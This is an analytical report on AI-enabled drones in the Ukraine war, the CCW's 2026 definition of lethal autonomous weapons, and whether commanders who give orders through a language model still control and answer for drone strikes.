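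It is hard to know how common these missions are. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that front-line soldiers had used the software in more than 70,000 operations. The officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. If other units used it about as often, it would take about 700 units to reach Kupriienko's total. He may be counting simpler jobs, such as flights by single drones. RUSI, a London defence institute, says in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

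RUSI calls Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, "swarm-like" and says that it involved machine vision and autopilot software. People chose the four airbases, since they had to get the drones there by truck, but it is less clear whether a pilot or the software picked out each bomber. Chatham House cites reports that AI was trained on museum aircraft to identify where on a bomber a drone should strike. Those reports don't settle the question, because software can aim at a fuel tank after a person has chosen the plane. The attack is good evidence that cheap drones with free autopilots can do enormous damage, but it provides little evidence about whether people or software select the targets.

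### Drones that select their own targets

In March 2025 Bondar told interviewers that nobody had deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine, as Nover reported in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. By April 2026 she had changed her assessment. Her study of Russian drones concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

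Ukrainian military intelligence announced in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets with AI. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone's onboard computer is a Jetson Orin, a civilian module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots, and that Russia sends the drones out in groups of two to about six. CSIS adds that the computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in pictures.

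A powerful computer on a drone shows only that the drone could select a target, because the same computer can help it navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that American Tomahawk missiles navigated this way in the 1980s. The lack of a communications link is better evidence about human control. V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no modem or any other link. Nobody could have sent the later drones a command after launch, so either people had fixed the target beforehand or the software selected it.

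A reported group attack by Russian V2U drones may not have been autonomous. CSIS says that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection by a group. But the V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have seen the cluster and redirected the drones. Observers on the ground could not easily have told whether an operator was involved. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the Lancet, another Russian drone, thought its supposedly autonomous final approach looked more like a human pilot's flying.

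The evidence is better for an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. *The New York Times* investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian experts believe no pilot was involved. The drones, a version of the Molniya, had cameras but no antennas. About six flew together, and none sent out a radio signal. They also carried Jetson computers. The Russians had not encrypted the one in the drone that struck the city, so the experts could read its stored terrain pictures and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack. However, the evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones.

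According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to find propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, before reaching the tanks. The headline of Ruberry's report on the same attack, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), is a little misleading, because people chose the petrol station.

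The software seems to have made a flying error rather than mistaken people for a military target. The operators had already put civilians in danger by choosing a petrol station in a city. A ban on letting software select targets might not have saved anyone, since operators could have aimed the same drone at one particular tank. But the software did replace a pilot's last look at the target. A pilot with a video link would have had a chance to see who was standing there, but might not have turned the drone away.

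Ukraine is also moving toward weapons that select their own targets. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and describes an earlier trial of full autonomy as a one-off. Either the rules make an exception for tests or Ukraine is loosening them.

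### Language models in command software

Ukraine's main command system, Delta, is a shared digital map that shows troops where friendly and enemy forces are. It now has an AI assistant open to every user. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *АІ-асистент для роботи з DELTA став доступний усім користувачам*, the assistant answers common questions about how to use Delta, so that people need not read the manual or call support. That role does not include tasking drones.

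Ukraine uses a tool called Griselda to process intercepted Russian conversations and the thousands of messages that soldiers post in group chats each day, many of them sightings of Russian equipment. Griselda transcribes the audio, picks out names, places and events, and sends the results to Delta, where they appear on the map. Drone operators who see a new mark nearby can fly over and check it. Griselda's founder told CSIS that the tool cuts the human work by 99%.

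If Griselda misreads a message, a pilot may fly a drone to an empty field, but the pilot still looks at what is there. The model's mistake can affect where people search, and a pilot in a hurry may see what the map has led them to expect. The mistake cannot change a commander's order, because orders don't pass through Griselda.

Newer Ukrainian systems advise commanders more directly. According to *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026), Ukraine developed Marichka to cut battle planning to minutes. Another system, SPECTR, began field tests in September 2026. It looks for patterns in past strikes and troop movements, forecasts what Russian forces will do, and recommends responses to commanders, according to *Battlefield Intelligence Analysis Drives Ukraine's SPECTR* (Cross, 2026). A recommendation could strongly influence which targets a commander considers,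 but it is still advice to a person. Neither system is publicly known to turn a commander's words into instructions for drones.

Russia seems to be further behind. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* cites Russian military journals that rate the army's language processing at levels 1 to 3 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity, and its machine vision at levels 6 to 9. Russia has no certified military language tools in operational use. The study's summary says that Russian developers are already adapting open-weight models such as Mistral and Qwen for military purposes, but its detailed chapter mostly describes this as likely to happen. The first use will probably be drafting some of the paperwork that takes up more than 55% of Russian commanders' planning time. The US Army's T2COM (2025) found Russian networks using language models mainly to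 spread disinformation abroad.

Russia's most useful command software works without language. In a program called Glaz, a drone operator puts the crosshair on an object and clicks once. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which uses stored firing tables to calculate how the guns should aim. An officer passes the result to the gunners. CSIS says this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Glaz and Groza do much the same job as the translation step, but a click on a picture leaves much less to interpret than a sentence does.

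### Does jamming force the choice onto the machine?

People draw opposite lessons from the war. Some think it shows that software will have to choose targets. Jammers cut drones off from their pilots, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and cannot train good pilots fast enough. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes both armies as racing to depend less on operators and to get around jamming. Removing the V2U's modem fits this view well, because jammers cannot block signals to a drone that receives none.

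On the other view, soldiers have had strong reasons to let software choose targets but have mostly declined because it is not good enough. CSIS lists fog, darkness, decoys and dense cities among the things that make it less reliable. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian forces deliberately keep people in charge of selecting targets deep inside Russia because drones sent there spend hours over civilian areas. Choosing a target also takes more than recognising an object. ZIR can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but a minivan carrying ammunition looks the same as one carrying children.

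Jamming is a weaker argument for letting drones choose their own targets than its supporters think. Terminal guidance, which was invented to beat jamming, leaves the choice of target with the pilot. The pilot loses that choice only if jamming cuts the link before anyone has seen the target. Even then, a force can choose a fixed target in advance. The operators of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone work from plans of 15 to 20 pages that analysts prepare for each mission. A force can also control drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, although the cable adds weight and reduces range and payload.

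To attack a moving target deep in a jammed area, beyond the reach of a control cable, a force has to let software choose the target or give up the attack. Such targets are valuable, so commanders are under pressure to let software choose, but only in attacks of this kind.

The shortage of pilots is a separate problem, and it too has a less drastic solution than removing human control. Kupriienko says that Swarmer's software reduces a crew from nine people to three, one of whom still authorises the strike. But this leaves fewer people watching, and nobody seems to have measured whether three people notice mistakes as often as nine would.

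The argument from bad software weakens as software improves. If misidentification is the only reason to keep people choosing targets, that reason disappears once a program makes fewer mistakes than a tired pilot. The argument also matters only to militaries that care about mistakes, and Russia kept deploying the V2U after it had hurt civilians. Ukraine's caution about deep strikes therefore looks more like a policy than a technical necessity, and governments can change policies quickly in a war.

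### Pointing at a target and describing one

The high hit rates of terminal guidance are not evidence that language models can interpret orders reliably. The 70–80% hit rate in Bondar's study covers only the flight after the target has been chosen, whereas a language model's typical mistakes come earlier, when it works out which target is meant. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to a particular truck, and the red square immediately shows which one the software has selected. When a commander says "the truck by the barn", the software must find something that fits the description.

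The Zaporizhzhia attack is a closer match to an order given in words. Its operators gave the drone a place and a category of object, and the software was supposed to find an object of that kind. A commander who orders drones to search a wood and hit any rocket launchers they find is giving them much the same information. If armies start using such orders, they will rely on the kind of autonomy for which the war has produced the least evidence, and most of that evidence comes from wreckage.

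Ukrainian firms train small models for cheap chips, and a module that costs between $50 and $100 could not run a large general-purpose language model. For drones like these, a language model would have to interpret orders on the ground, before takeoff or while the link still worked. A commander would then have a chance to correct a mistake, but only until jamming began. A drone using terminal guidance flies uncorrected for seconds or perhaps a minute or two, whereas one searching a wood might follow a misread order for an hour.

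Good terminal guidance would also make misread orders more harmful. Suppose that a language model gives the drones the wrong target in 10 out of every 100 orders, and that each order sends one drone. If pilots without guidance succeed about 15% of the time, 1 or 2 of those 10 drones would hit the wrong target (10 × 0.15 = 1.5). If guidance raises the success rate to 75%, 7 or 8 would (10 × 0.75 = 7.5). The share of hits that are wrong stays at one in ten, because guidance improves the correct strikes equally. But ordinary FPV drones currently fail so often that many bad decisions don't kill anyone, and better guidance would reduce that accidental protection.

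## What have states agreed in Geneva, and does it cover a model that interprets orders?

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's member states agreed on a report that describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and how people should keep control of one. The report is not a treaty. Its drafters do not seem to have had language models in mind, but their description of an autonomous weapon probably covers a commercial model that interprets orders, as long as its output goes straight to armed drones.

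### From the first meetings to the report

The CCW's members took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over, and in 2023 the members gave it three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". SIPRI explains that this left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The GGE decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 members can block a text.

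The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks. He circulated one version on 5 June 2026, put it into a draft report on 7 July, and suggested further changes on 11 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts of the final session. On the last evening he proposed to "stop the clock", meaning to keep working past midnight without changing the official date. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

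Language models hardly featured in the final session, if they featured at all. The United Nations transcript of one long debate on human control shows that 24 states spoke without mentioning them. The chair did not mention them either when he explained his revised draft on 3 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the year's working papers and side events, and none of their titles refers to language models. A delegation may have raised the subject in another meeting. Still, applying the report to a model that interprets orders means using wording that states chose with other machines in mind.

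### What paragraph 25 covers

The CCW's members have come closest to an agreed definition in paragraph 25. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

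A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group had understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he stressed that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for or what it mainly does. The group had considered proposals to use those other tests and had not adopted them. A drone stack that can find and kill people without an operator's help therefore counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even if its owner mostly uses it for reconnaissance.

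He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which matters a great deal for spoken orders. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category of targets, the system determines which objects in the category to attack, and a system that can do this remains within paragraph 25. So three tanks that a soldier has seen and marked are a specific group, whereas "enemy tanks" is a category. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only targets or groups that an operator has selected.

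The drone that Russian operators sent to find propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case. The operators could argue that the tanks at that station were a group they had determined. But if they relied on the software to identify the tanks, they had given it a category and a place to search. The second description seems to fit the chair's explanation better.

The words "operating together" were new. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had referred to a "functionally integrated combination", and the June 2026 version to "functionally integrated technological components". Sari thinks the older wording limited the definition to components that a weapon needs in order to operate. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The data help, but the battery can fire without them, so the station would not be part of the weapon under that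 wording.

In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms they interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts this, with good reason. A launcher is part of a missile system by design, but sensors, computers and weapons on a network can work together in combinations that change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list the parts of such a system in advance.

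In a briefing note, the campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned that the earlier phrase "an integrated combination" could imply that everything had to be in one physical unit, when in practice the functions may be spread out. The September wording removes most of that worry. Under it, a drone and a language model on a server many kilometres away can be parts of one weapon system.

### Is the model part of the weapon?

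The table applies paragraph 25, as the chair explained it, to four versions of a hypothetical system in which an armed force connects a commercial language model to a group of armed drones. Because the test is capability, each row describes the most that version can do without further human help.

| What the drone stack can do | Is it a lethal autonomous weapon system? |
| --- | --- |
| The model plans a route, and a pilot finds and marks the target | No |
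| A soldier marks three tanks on a screen, and the model divides them among the drones | Probably not, because the soldier determined the group |
| A commander describes three tanks aloud, and the model works out which ones are meant | Unclear |
| A commander names a category, such as rocket launchers, and the drones find and attack examples | Yes |

The third row is unclear because the model can translate a description into either a group or a category. A commander who has seen three launchers by a barn may say, "Hit the launchers by the barn." If the model passes on the positions of those three, the commander has determined the group. If it instructs the drones to attack anything near the barn that looks like a launcher, the system selects targets within a category. Because the commander's words are the same in both cases, whether people chose the targets depends on how the model translated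 the order, and the commander may not know which instruction the drones received.

In practice the capability test will settle many of these cases. A stack that can handle the order about the barn can usually handle "hit any launchers you find" too, and that capability brings it under paragraph 25 whichever order the commander gives. An armed force that wants to stay outside paragraph 25 would have to remove the capability, for instance with a validator that rejects every instruction that doesn't refer to a target a person has marked.

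The model may still not be a component of the weapon. Under the June wording, as Sari reads it, the model would be a component only if the drones needed it to operate. If they also accepted orders through a map and menus, they would not need it, and the model, like the weather station, would not be a component. Under the September wording, the model is a component whenever it works together with the drones, even if the operator could have used the menus instead. The change therefore matters more for a translation layer than for most other parts of a drone stack.

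There is also a respectable argument that the model is not part of the weapon, and some of it comes from Sari's own work. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which give people assessments and recommendations but do not apply force themselves. A model that turns speech into a draft order, which a commander then reads and approves, looks much more like decision support. A staff officer's word processor is not part of a weapon, and it would be odd to treat the model differently. One could also argue that a model which finished its work before takeoff prepared the weapon but did not operate together with it.

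That argument holds only when a person makes a real decision between the model's output and the drones' action. If the output goes directly to the drones, the commander has no decision left for the model to support. The point about timing is also weak for any model that keeps revising the plan during the flight, as UAVGENT does in simulation. And a model that supplies a search area the commander left out does more than transmit the order.

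Sari also raises the opposite worry, that paragraph 25, read literally, might cover an individual component just because it could contribute to an attack. Taken to its limit, that reading would make every chat assistant on a military network part of a weapon. The paragraph's grammar counts against this, since the combination must be capable of selecting and engaging targets. A model does not operate together with a weapon until somebody connects them, but after that its civilian purpose makes no difference. The same is true of the hobbyists' autopilot that steered Ukraine's drones to Russian airbases.

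A model that interprets orders may also define its own set of targets. Sari writes that most people assume autonomous weapons do not do this, and much of the legal debate rests on that assumption. Under it, operators set a target profile, and the system looks for things that match. With a spoken order, the operator may say only "rocket launchers", and the model may write the profile. Drafters who want operators to define the targets would therefore have to specify whether naming a category is enough.

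This affects when an attacker must check the target. The ICRC suggests that operators must complete the legally required verification before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that they cannot, because the duty concerns the specific person or object that the weapon will attack, and nobody yet knows which one that is. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful and establishing which object is the target. A commander who orders drones to search for launchers can do only some of this before takeoff. If Sari is right, part of the verification has to happen during the flight, after the model has influenced what the drones are looking for.

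### Weapons reviews and model updates

Sari points out that a broad reading of paragraph 25 could extend the duty to review weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to assets that are not themselves weapons but may contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting. He adds that it is unclear whether states intended this.

When a model interprets orders for drones, it makes sense to review the whole drone system, including the model. A lawyer would learn little from a general-purpose model alone about what happens when a commander uses it to direct armed drones, and testing the drones without the model would show how well they follow instructions but not whether those instructions match the orders. The same model would not need a weapons review if staff used it on an office computer to summarise reports.

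Updates are harder to deal with. Legal reviews of later modifications came up repeatedly in the final session, and the topic notes in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) refer to changes that may affect targeting or engagement functions. Participants disagreed about how large a change must be to require a review. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had asked in March for the word "significant" to be deleted because it considered it too permissive. Mexico, Belgium and others objected to "substantial". In den Bosch then told delegates that his 3 September draft used "material" throughout because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous.

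The meaning of "material" is not obviously clearer when the change is a new version of a language model. The vendor may have improved the model's ability to write code without changing anything military, and the drones' own software stays the same. But the new version may interpret "the far side of the village" differently, and this will not appear in the vendor's description of the update. The only good way to find out is to give both versions the same orders and compare the instructions they produce.

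Such a test need not be expensive. Suppose reviewers put 300 realistic orders, some of them vague, through the new version in simulation and find no misreadings. If the model misread 1% or more of such orders, that result would occur less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Reviewers could repeat the test with each update, and a failure would show that the change was material, whatever the vendor called it. The result would apply only to orders like those tested, so reviewers would also have to learn what commanders actually say.

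A state can avoid most surprises by staying on one version of the model, which is easiest with an open-weight model running on its own computers. If the state uses a model on a vendor's servers, it needs a contract that bars the vendor from changing the version without notice.

Not every state accepts that the report obliges it to do any of this. The chair amended the passage on reviews because national obligations vary. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, put on record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It also said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A reviewer can test how a model translates orders without seeing its training data, so withholding this material would hinder a review less than an investigation into why a model misread an order.

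### What the last drafts changed

Human Rights Watch credits the final report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it says the text lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability because Russia, the United States and other states had them removed. Austria later complained to the Review Conference's preparatory committee that a few delegations had made last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

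The removal of references to design and development matters for AI companies. Long before any armed force buys a model, its vendor has made most of the choices that determine how it handles an ambiguous order. Without those references, the report mainly covers the people who use the weapon, who may have had no influence on those choices.

#### "Control and human judgment"

The June text's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment" in the September version. Belgium reminded delegates that the June phrase was itself a retreat from "meaningful human control", which it and many others had originally wanted.

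Israel supported the new wording because the old phrase suggested that someone must control a weapon continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, and decisions about planning and activation. The United Kingdom thought that people are only one source of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Both arguments have some merit, because a validator that enforces a geofence is a real form of control that works even when nobody is watching.

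Pakistan replied that if "human" applies only to judgement, readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. Finland's contribution to the same debate shows that this fear was reasonable. Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return for its operators, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could still abort the attack after that point. For the translation step, the older wording would have focused attention on the person who sets the validator's limits, while the newer wording makes it easier to count a model's checks on its own output as control.

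The delegates also disagreed about whether a judgement before launch is enough. One version allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy this requirement in good faith, however little they could do to restrain the weapon afterwards. That concern applies when a model misreads an order, because the drones then carry out a different attack from the one the commander described and judged.

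Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has seconds to react. Norway wanted similar wording that also covered reassessment when circumstances change. It replied that people would need to be able to act only when the law requires a judgement, which meets Singapore's objection. On Norway's reading, people would need more ability to intervene with a drone that searches a wood for an hour than with a gun that shoots down missiles.

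#### Predictability, traceability and explainability

The July draft's requirements that a weapon operate predictably and traceably would have affected language models most directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the provision essential. For a model that translates orders into instructions, predictability would have meant that the same order, or two wordings of it, reliably produced the same instructions. Traceability would have meant a record connecting the commander's words to the model's output and then to the strike.

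Explainability would have been the hardest to achieve. A language model can give a plausible reason for choosing one road over another, but that reason may not be what caused the choice. A developer might have had to limit the model to filling in a form and use ordinary software, whose steps an engineer can inspect, for the rest.

Some delegations objected that the terms were not agreed language in IHL and had no shared meaning. The chair tried to keep them by adding explanations, and they were still in his draft of 3 September, but states deleted them before adopting the report. The chair later told the preparatory committee that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is a useful standard for a commander. But Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that an adequate understanding of a system's effects depends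 on the qualities the deleted terms described. This is hard to dispute for a language model, because a commander cannot anticipate the effects of an order without knowing roughly how the model will interpret it.

#### Changes to the mission

The draft that states discussed at the start of the week would have ensured that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A revised version applied only to substantial changes and allowed a human to authorise them.

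Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that systems can lawfully update themselves within limits that people set beforehand. China thought the clause could imply constant human control and would rule out reliable advance authorisation. The United States called it problematic in practice and in law. Some version probably survived these objections, because the chair kept the clause in his 3 September draft, Türkiye referred to a paragraph on mission parameters on the last evening, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions.

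Such a clause would stop a model from enlarging the search area mid-flight, as UAVGENT's did, unless a person approved. It would not cover the more common problem of parameters the commander never set. If an order includes no time limit and the model supplies one of three hours, the model has not changed anything the commander set. A rule for the translation step would have to require human approval for every parameter the model fills in, as well as for later changes.

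Belgium also noticed that the clause did not specify which human had to approve a change, so the weapon might propose one to an employee of its manufacturer, who could accept it. Belgium suggested adding "a human operating the system". The addition would matter particularly with a commercial model, because the vendor can change how it interprets orders without being involved in the operation. When In den Bosch presented the next draft, he did not mention the amendment.

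#### The number of engagements

The July draft listed the number of engagements among the limits that people could place on a weapon, but the chair's later suggestions left it out. Denmark welcomed the deletion. China wanted to shorten the list further, keeping types of targets but removing scale, duration and area, arguing that different battles call for different measures. Norway, Nigeria, the ICRC and others asked the chair to restore the number of engagements. When he presented the 3 September draft, he gave no indication that he had done so.

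Norway conceded that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but argued that a weapon stays closer to its commander's intent if it must get fresh authorisation after a set number of them. This safeguard is especially good for spoken orders because, even if a model misinterprets "the launchers", ordinary software can count strikes without understanding any words. If the drones must stop after two strikes, a misread order can lead to at most two wrong strikes before a person has to look again. A state may still set such a limit under "scale of operation", but the phrase doesn't explicitly mention one.

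### Missions authorised in advance

Türkiye joined the consensus on the basis of a statement that the chair agreed to put on the record. According to the statement, the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. The statement also said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control.

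This is hardly controversial for navigation, since no one wants a drone to ask permission before it flies around a tree. Few of the states that defended human control asked for constant supervision, and Norway said explicitly that it was not asking for it.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as authorisation. A commander who sees and accepts a map showing the search area, time limit and permitted targets has authorised those parameters, but one who says a single sentence and never sees how the model interpreted it has authorised, at most, the parts they mentioned. The clause would not protect against misinterpretation if giving an order authorised any reasonable interpretation of it, as someone could argue by analogy with a general's order to a captain. The drones would then always be acting within authorised parameters, however many of them the model had supplied. Türkiye did not address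 this point, and its statement does not bind other states.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on Saturday 21 November. According to Jurist, the members gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

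The United States wanted voluntary norms rather than immediate treaty prohibitions, but in September it described three measures as always necessary under the law on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only "to the extent feasible". A state could say that no such measure was feasible for a drone that had lost its radio link.

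Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing IHL governs these weapons. It had told the preparatory committee in September that human control is important for compliance with the law, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Russia also said that autonomous weapons have advantages that can reduce the harm from their use. If each state sets its own forms of control, a state could decide that a spoken order is enough, and there would be no international standard against it.

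Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve none of the outstanding disagreements. The new mandate goes somewhat further because it requires the GGE to produce an instrument, but it does not include the treaty negotiations Austria wanted.

Many states support a treaty. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating one, including 70 CCW members, about 55% of the CCW's membership. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second count used a broader criterion, so the difference between the totals does not show that support grew.

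The ICRC regretted that states did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. It wants stronger rules than the September report contains, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day can be a lawful target and then stop being one before a weapon strikes it.

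That restriction would also make the translation step safer. "Tank" has a fairly stable meaning, and a validator can hold a list of permitted military objects. But what "the house they're using" refers to depends on who is inside, how recently anyone checked, and which house the speaker had in mind. Under the ICRC's restriction, a commander could not lawfully order an autonomous weapon to attack "the house they're using." A model could still send drones after the wrong tank, or after one outside the area the commander meant.

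The GGE could use its next two years to settle whether a model that interprets orders is a component of a weapon, and whether people must approve the parameters the model supplies. Its members will decide by consensus again, so the United States, Russia or any other member could block a binding protocol in 2028.

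## Does a person who gives orders through a language model still control the strike and answer for it?

A person's control over the strike depends on how much of the attack the order specifies. Someone who names one vehicle and its position keeps most of the control a drone pilot would have, but telling drones to hold a river crossing leaves almost every decision about force to software. Responsibility depends only partly on control, because people can answer for using a risky system even if they did not control what it hit.

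### Three orders

Suppose that an armed force connects a general-purpose language model to six drones with one warhead each. Staff have set a geofence around the district and a flight limit of two hours. The model turns spoken orders into instructions and sends them straight to the drones. An officer might give any of these orders:

- "Attack the tank by the pump house."
- "Attack any armoured vehicle that leaves the wood before dusk."
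- "Hold the river crossing."

The table shows who or what settles each order parameter. Its entries are inferences from the wording of the orders, not test results.

| Order parameter | The tank | The wood | The crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Speaker | Speaker picks the category, and the model decides what belongs in it | Model |
| Area | Speaker | Speaker picks the wood, and the model decides how far from it the drones may follow | Model, inside the preset geofence |
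| Duration | Preset rule | Speaker, though the model turns "dusk" into a clock time | Preset rule |
| Number of attacks | Speaker wants one vehicle destroyed, and the model decides whether to send a second drone | Speaker, if "any" means "every" | Model, up to six |
| Condition for stopping | Model | Model | Model |

None of the orders includes a condition for stopping. If refugees sit down to rest beside the tank, the law may require the attackers to stop, but the officer has not told the drones to look out for people. Even a clear order can therefore leave a legally important decision to the model unless staff have written a rule for it.

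The tank order comes closest to meeting the conditions that the main accounts of meaningful human control share. The officer has decided to destroy a particular vehicle and knows enough to judge whether that is lawful. The information will still be good if the drones arrive within minutes. But it is doubtful whether the drones will do what the officer means. Pump houses often have water tanks, and if the model took "tank" to mean one of those, it would send the drones to destroy a water supply. A validator that accepts only vehicles as targets would catch that mistake, but not a mix-up between two armoured vehicles.

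With the wood order, the officer knows what kind of target the drones will attack but not which vehicles will come out, or when. The order probably meets the conditions if staff have good evidence that only enemy troops are in the wood and that no civilians use the roads around it, but not if a village road runs through the wood. Much also depends on how the model interprets the order's terms. "Armoured vehicle" could include the armoured cars that aid agencies and journalists drive in war zones, and "dusk" could mean sunset or the end of twilight, which are about half an hour apart in much of Europe.

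The crossing order meets almost none of the conditions. The officer has decided that the crossing matters but has not decided to attack anything. "Hold" could mean stopping enemy armour, stopping all soldiers, or stopping every vehicle that approaches, and it does not settle whether the drones may use force at all. The officer cannot have judged the lawfulness of attacks they never considered. The geofence and the flight limit constrain the drones, but staff chose them for the whole district, not for this task.

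### The interface argument

Vendors and officials who describe a model as a translator are relying on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A tool that only converts an instruction from one form into another leaves the decision with the person who gave the instruction.
2. A language model at the translation step only converts instructions.
3. So a person who gives orders through the model controls the strike as much as someone who enters the instructions by hand.

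A language model that interprets orders is usually compared to a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Nobody thinks the compiler decided what the program should do. If the comparison holds, a language model might even improve control, because an officer can express a purpose more easily in speech than through menus. This is roughly what American diplomats want. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, quotes their view that the key issue is ensuring "machines help effectuate the intention of commanders".

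The second premise is the weak one. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper about civilian computing infrastructure, gives language models a "specific and bounded role" between human intent and automated control, but acknowledges that goals in ordinary language are underspecified. An operator's request may not identify which computing jobs to move, which sites can take them, or which constraint should take priority when two conflict. The model has to turn that request into precise objectives and limits, so it is more than an interface because it supplies details the operator left out.

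A compiler normally does not do this. If a program uses an undefined quantity, the compiler reports an error and stops. It can choose which processor instructions to use, but the language's written definition allows only choices that don't change what the program does. C is a partial exception because its definition leaves the meaning of some faulty programs open, which programmers regard as a hazard.

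Machines have always had defaults, but a person chose those defaults and can write them in a manual. If staff decide that drones may follow a vehicle for 500 metres beyond the wood, that preset rule determines the area, and the officer can learn it. The officer cannot learn the limit in advance if the model sets it at 500 metres one day and two kilometres the next.

A better defence is to make the second premise true. Developers could restrict the model to filling in a form with values the speaker gave, and have ordinary software refuse the order if any box is empty. The model would then be much more like a compiler, and the argument would succeed for the tank order. The crossing order would leave the form nearly blank, so the software would refuse it.

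Even then, the conclusion would follow only if the model converted the order accurately. If the model turns an officer's correct order into an incorrect instruction, the officer has made a decision but does not control what happens next.

### The judgement argument

The opposing argument starts from the gaps in the order:

1. An order that leaves a parameter open is compatible with several different attacks.
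2. Whatever fills in the parameter determines which of those attacks takes place.
3. Choosing between attacks that differ in whom they may harm is an exercise of judgement.
4. So a model that fills in such a parameter exercises some of the judgement that the attack requires.

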